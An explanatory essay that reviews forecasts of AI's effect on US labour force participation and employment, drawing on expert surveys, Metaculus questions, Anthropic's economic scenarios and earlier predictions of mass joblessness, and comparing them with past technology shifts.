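*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed expert forecasts. Between October 2025 and February 2026, the researchers surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy institutes, 401 members of the public and 38 "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The survey took about eight hours. Only 3% of the 4,866 experts they invited finished it, and two of the 69 economists came from their list of well-known names.

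Respondents first gave their overall forecast for each outcome. They then gave another for each of three levels of AI progress by the end of 2030:

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Does half of freelance jobs that take a person a day | Does almost all jobs that take five days | Surpasses all freelance engineers |
| Research | Writes literature reviews like a capable PhD student | Runs labs that make rapid advances in solar cells | Cuts years of research to months or days |
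| Robots | Unload dishwashers in some homes | Do the dishes as fast as people | Can help in any home or factory |
| Economists' average probability | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |

An ability counted only if AI could match a person's cost and reliability. The scenarios described what AI could do, and respondents had to judge for themselves how quickly employers would use it.

These are the median forecasts for the participation rate, which stood at 62.6% in early 2025:

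| | 2030, overall | 2030, rapid AI | 2050, overall | 2050, rapid AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 61.0% | 59.1% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| AI experts | 61.1% | 60.0% | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 62.0% | 59.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| Public | 62.0% | 60.6% | 60.0% | 57.7% |

Even in the rapid-AI scenario, where machines outperform people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030, the median economist expects 55% of adults to have or want a job in 2050. The economists also expect 6% unemployment, so about 52% of adults would be in work (0.55 × 0.94), much the same as in France now. The AI experts' forecasts imply just under 50%.

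The economists are very unsure, however. Their 80% range for 2050 with rapid AI runs from 45.5% to 61%, according to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), a summary by the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the survey. At the bottom of that range, about 43% of adults would have jobs, a smaller share than in Italy today.

Karger and colleagues pooled the economists' answers, which gave a 14.3% chance of a participation rate below 45% by 2050 in the rapid scenario. The economists gave that scenario a 14% chance, so it contributes about 2 percentage points to the overall chance of participation below 45%. The published results group all rates below 45% together, so they don't include the probability of participation falling to roughly 21%, the rate at which only one adult in five would have a job.

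Karger and colleagues attribute about half of the rapid scenario's fall in participation to AI, equivalent to around 10 million jobs. Participation falls by 7 percentage points from its early 2026 level with rapid AI progress, and by 2.8 points with slow progress. The difference of 4.2 points is 60% of the 7-point fall, which they round down to about half because the two scenarios may differ in other ways.

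Most of the gap between these economists' forecast and the CBO's has little to do with AI. Even if AI progresses slowly, the economists expect participation of 59.2% in 2050, 3 points below the CBO's figure. Including their other scenarios widens the gap by only about another point.

The economists expect AI to affect workers' share of income more than the number of workers. They forecast that if AI advances rapidly, the labour share will fall from 55.5% to 45% by 2050, a drop of about a fifth, while participation will fall by about an eighth.

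### What the economists disagree about

Economists who expected little change often argued that earlier technologies, such as electricity and personal computers, took decades to affect productivity. Others mentioned shortages of energy and chips. Karger and colleagues concede that showing respondents charts of historical data may have kept their forecasts too close to past trends.

The survey suggests that different views on how fast AI will improve explain little of the disagreement between optimists and pessimists about jobs, although the economist Tom Cunningham has argued that they account for it. The middle half of the economists gave rapid AI a probability of between 6.7% and 20%. Moving from slow to rapid AI lowers the median forecast for 2050 by 4.2 points, so that difference in probability would change a forecast by only about half a point (0.133 × 4.2).

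A formal breakdown of the spread in the 2050 forecasts supports the same conclusion. Disagreement about participation in a given scenario accounts for 39.7% of the spread, and disagreement about which scenario will occur accounts for 0.2%. Most of the rest comes from each economist's own uncertainty.

The scenarios stop in 2030, though. Two economists who both assume rapid progress by then may picture very different machines in 2050, and the calculation would count this as disagreement about economics. That may be one reason disagreement within scenarios accounts for 11.6% of the spread in the 2030 forecasts, much less than in the 2050 forecasts.

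### Retraining, basic income and guaranteed jobs

The survey also asked how policies would change participation in 2030. These are the economists' median answers:

| Policy | Effect on overall forecast | Effect with rapid AI | Economists in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to $25,000 a year for retraining displaced workers | +0.5 points | +1 point | 71.8% |
| $1,000 a month for every adult | −2 points | −2 points | 37.4% |
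| A federal job for anyone who wants one | +1 point | +2 points | 13.7% |

A fall of two points is about 5.5 million people. The lottery results suggest a larger fall in employment, of 4 to 11 points among people of working age. The two-point figure includes pensioners, few of whom work anyway, but this explains only part of the difference. The proposal in the survey also includes a 15% sales tax, which would take back some of the money through higher prices and so weaken the income effect.

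None of these effects is large compared with a fall to one in five. But some economists warned that retraining might not keep up with rapid progress in AI, because machines might learn new work faster than people.

### Forecasts since the survey

The survey closed before much of the AI progress of 2026. The AI Futures Project forecasts when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one forecaster moved his median date for this from late 2029 to mid-2028. By November the group gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028. A separate panel of experts and superforecasters had also raised its expectations of AI's impact by the spring, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

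The economists would probably now give rapid AI a much higher probability than 14%. Even if they were certain of it, their median forecast for 2050 would still be 55%, unless they also changed their minds about how it would affect employment. Karger and colleagues report that a second group, surveyed in February 2026, thought rapid AI more likely but gave similar economic forecasts.

### Forecasts of very low employment

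By June 2026, 48 people had answered *When will the US labor force participation rate fall below 10%?* on Metaculus, a website that combines volunteers' predictions. Their median date was March 2072, and the middle half of their combined forecast ran from August 2043 to 2197. Participation would have to fall below 20% first, so these forecasters presumably expect paid work to become a minority activity sooner.

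Some forecasters on Metaculus expected US labor force participation to average 42% in the 2040s. In December 2024, the median forecast on the same question, *What will be the average US labor force participation rate* (2021), was 50.1%. Forecasters saw almost no chance of a sudden collapse, giving a 1% probability on *Will the U.S. employment to population ratio fall below 30% before 2030?* (2024).

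These numbers come from small groups, and those for the 2040s come from only 16 people. People who choose to answer questions about the end of work may also be more likely than most to expect it, and nobody can check a forecast for 2072 until then.

A larger group on the same site expects much less change. By December 2026, 61 people had forecast total US employment in 2035 for Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub*. The median of their combined forecast was 2.2% below the 2025 level, and the middle half ran from a fall of 11.3% to a rise of 4.5%. If the adult population grew by 4% over the decade, about 56% of adults would have jobs at the median, and about 51% after an 11.3% fall. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects about 3% more jobs, according to Metaculus' *Introducing the Labor Automation Forecasting Hub*.

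Forecasters expected employment to rise by 0.7% if AI stopped improving on standard tests. They therefore seem to expect further AI progress to eliminate about 3% of jobs by 2035. They also expect the average working week to shrink from about 38 hours to 36.5, which would reduce total hours worked by more than the job losses would.

Forecasters disagree mainly about how long displacement will take. Patrick Molgaard points out that the number of photographic process workers took five years to halve, even though digital cameras had made most of their work obsolete. Another forecaster, quoted by Metaculus, expects jobs to survive until 2030 because many include some part that still needs a person. By 2035, however, this forecaster thinks AI will have improved enough to cause mass unemployment.

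### Anthropic's scenarios

Anthropic's research institute has published employment figures for a more disruptive case. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models the effects of three paths for AI up to 2030 but does not estimate how likely each one is.

In the extreme scenario, AI can help with 50% of all work and people use it for 60% of that, so it affects 30% of all tasks and roughly half of office and professional work. AI does nine-tenths of the work it affects without a person, and no new tasks for people appear. Displaced office workers must look for jobs in construction, care and other fields, and few find one quickly.

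| By 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in office and professional jobs since mid-2026 | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
| Unemployment rate | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Labour share of income | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Employment rate, if participation stays at 61.8% | 59.4% | 59.0% | 54.4% |

The last row is calculated from the unemployment rates because the model assumes a fixed supply of workers. It does not allow for people retiring early or giving up looking for a job, so the real fall in employment could be larger. The model also leaves out advances in robotics, which Korinek and colleagues give as the main reason they stop at 2030. In the extreme scenario, wages outside office and professional work end up 34% higher than they would be without AI, because machines cannot do those jobs and demand for that work grows. If the model included capable robots, workers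 could no longer turn to those jobs.

### People who expect most work to end

The best-known warnings about AI and jobs are less extreme than they sound. In 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said AI could raise unemployment to 10–20% within five years. At the current participation rate, 20% unemployment would still leave about half of adults in work. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, expects whole classes of jobs to disappear but also expects people to find new things to do.

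In November 2025 Elon Musk said that work would become optional within 10 to 20 years, because AI and robots would produce everything people need, and compared having a job to growing vegetables as a hobby. Bill Gates said earlier that year that within a decade people would not be needed "for most things", although he thought they would keep some activities, such as baseball, for themselves. Neither man gave an employment rate. Many lottery winners keep their jobs, which suggests that work could still be common if it were optional.

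In *A World Without Work* (2020), the economist Daniel Susskind expects demand for human work to wither gradually during this century as machines take over more tasks, including many of the new ones that economic growth creates. He does not give a date.

AI researchers' forecasts of when machines could do all human work depend heavily on how the question is worded. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. The date was 2116 when the question was about machines doing every occupation better and more cheaply. The two questions describe nearly the same technology, so the 69-year gap suggests that such dates are little more than guesses. Both questions were also about what would be possible, not what employers would do.

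### Earlier predictions of mass joblessness

In 1995 the American writer Jeremy Rifkin published *The End of Work*, the most famous such prediction of its time. He argued that displaced farm workers had once moved to factories, and displaced factory workers to services, but that computers were now replacing people in all three sectors at once. He expected the new knowledge industries to employ only a small elite, and mass employment to disappear from nearly all industrial countries within a century. He also cited a forecast that by about 2025 only 2% of the world's workers would be needed to make all the goods people wanted.

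Factories alone still employ about one in seven of the world's workers. In the United States, employment has risen from 125 million people in 1995 to about 164 million, and the prime-age employment rate is about one percentage point higher. Rifkin was partly right about American factories, which have lost about a quarter of their jobs, but he underestimated how many jobs services would add. Employment in health care and social assistance has roughly doubled, because computers that could keep patients' records could not wash, move or comfort them.

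He also estimated how many workers firms would employ from how many production would need with the best machines. But firms may have no reason to buy those machines where wages are low. In 2013, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation, based on their judgement of what computers might become able to do, perhaps within a decade or two. Many readers similarly took this as a forecast of job losses. The prime-age employment rate has since risen from about 76% to 80.7%.

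In 2016, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton mistakenly said hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better within five years. The United States now has more radiologists than it did then. Reading scans is only part of their job, and hospitals have kept asking for more scans.

Musk and Gates may be repeating this error, since their dates seem to refer to what machines will be able to do. Rifkin's other mistake, about services, is less certain to recur, because AI can already do much of the office work that employed people who left factories. Machines still can't do most care and manual work, and Metaculus forecasters expect the number of registered nurses to grow by 12% between 2025 and 2035 while the number of software developers falls by 10%. If robots become able to do those jobs cheaply too, the failure of Rifkin's forecast will be a poor reason to expect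 new kinds of jobs to appear.
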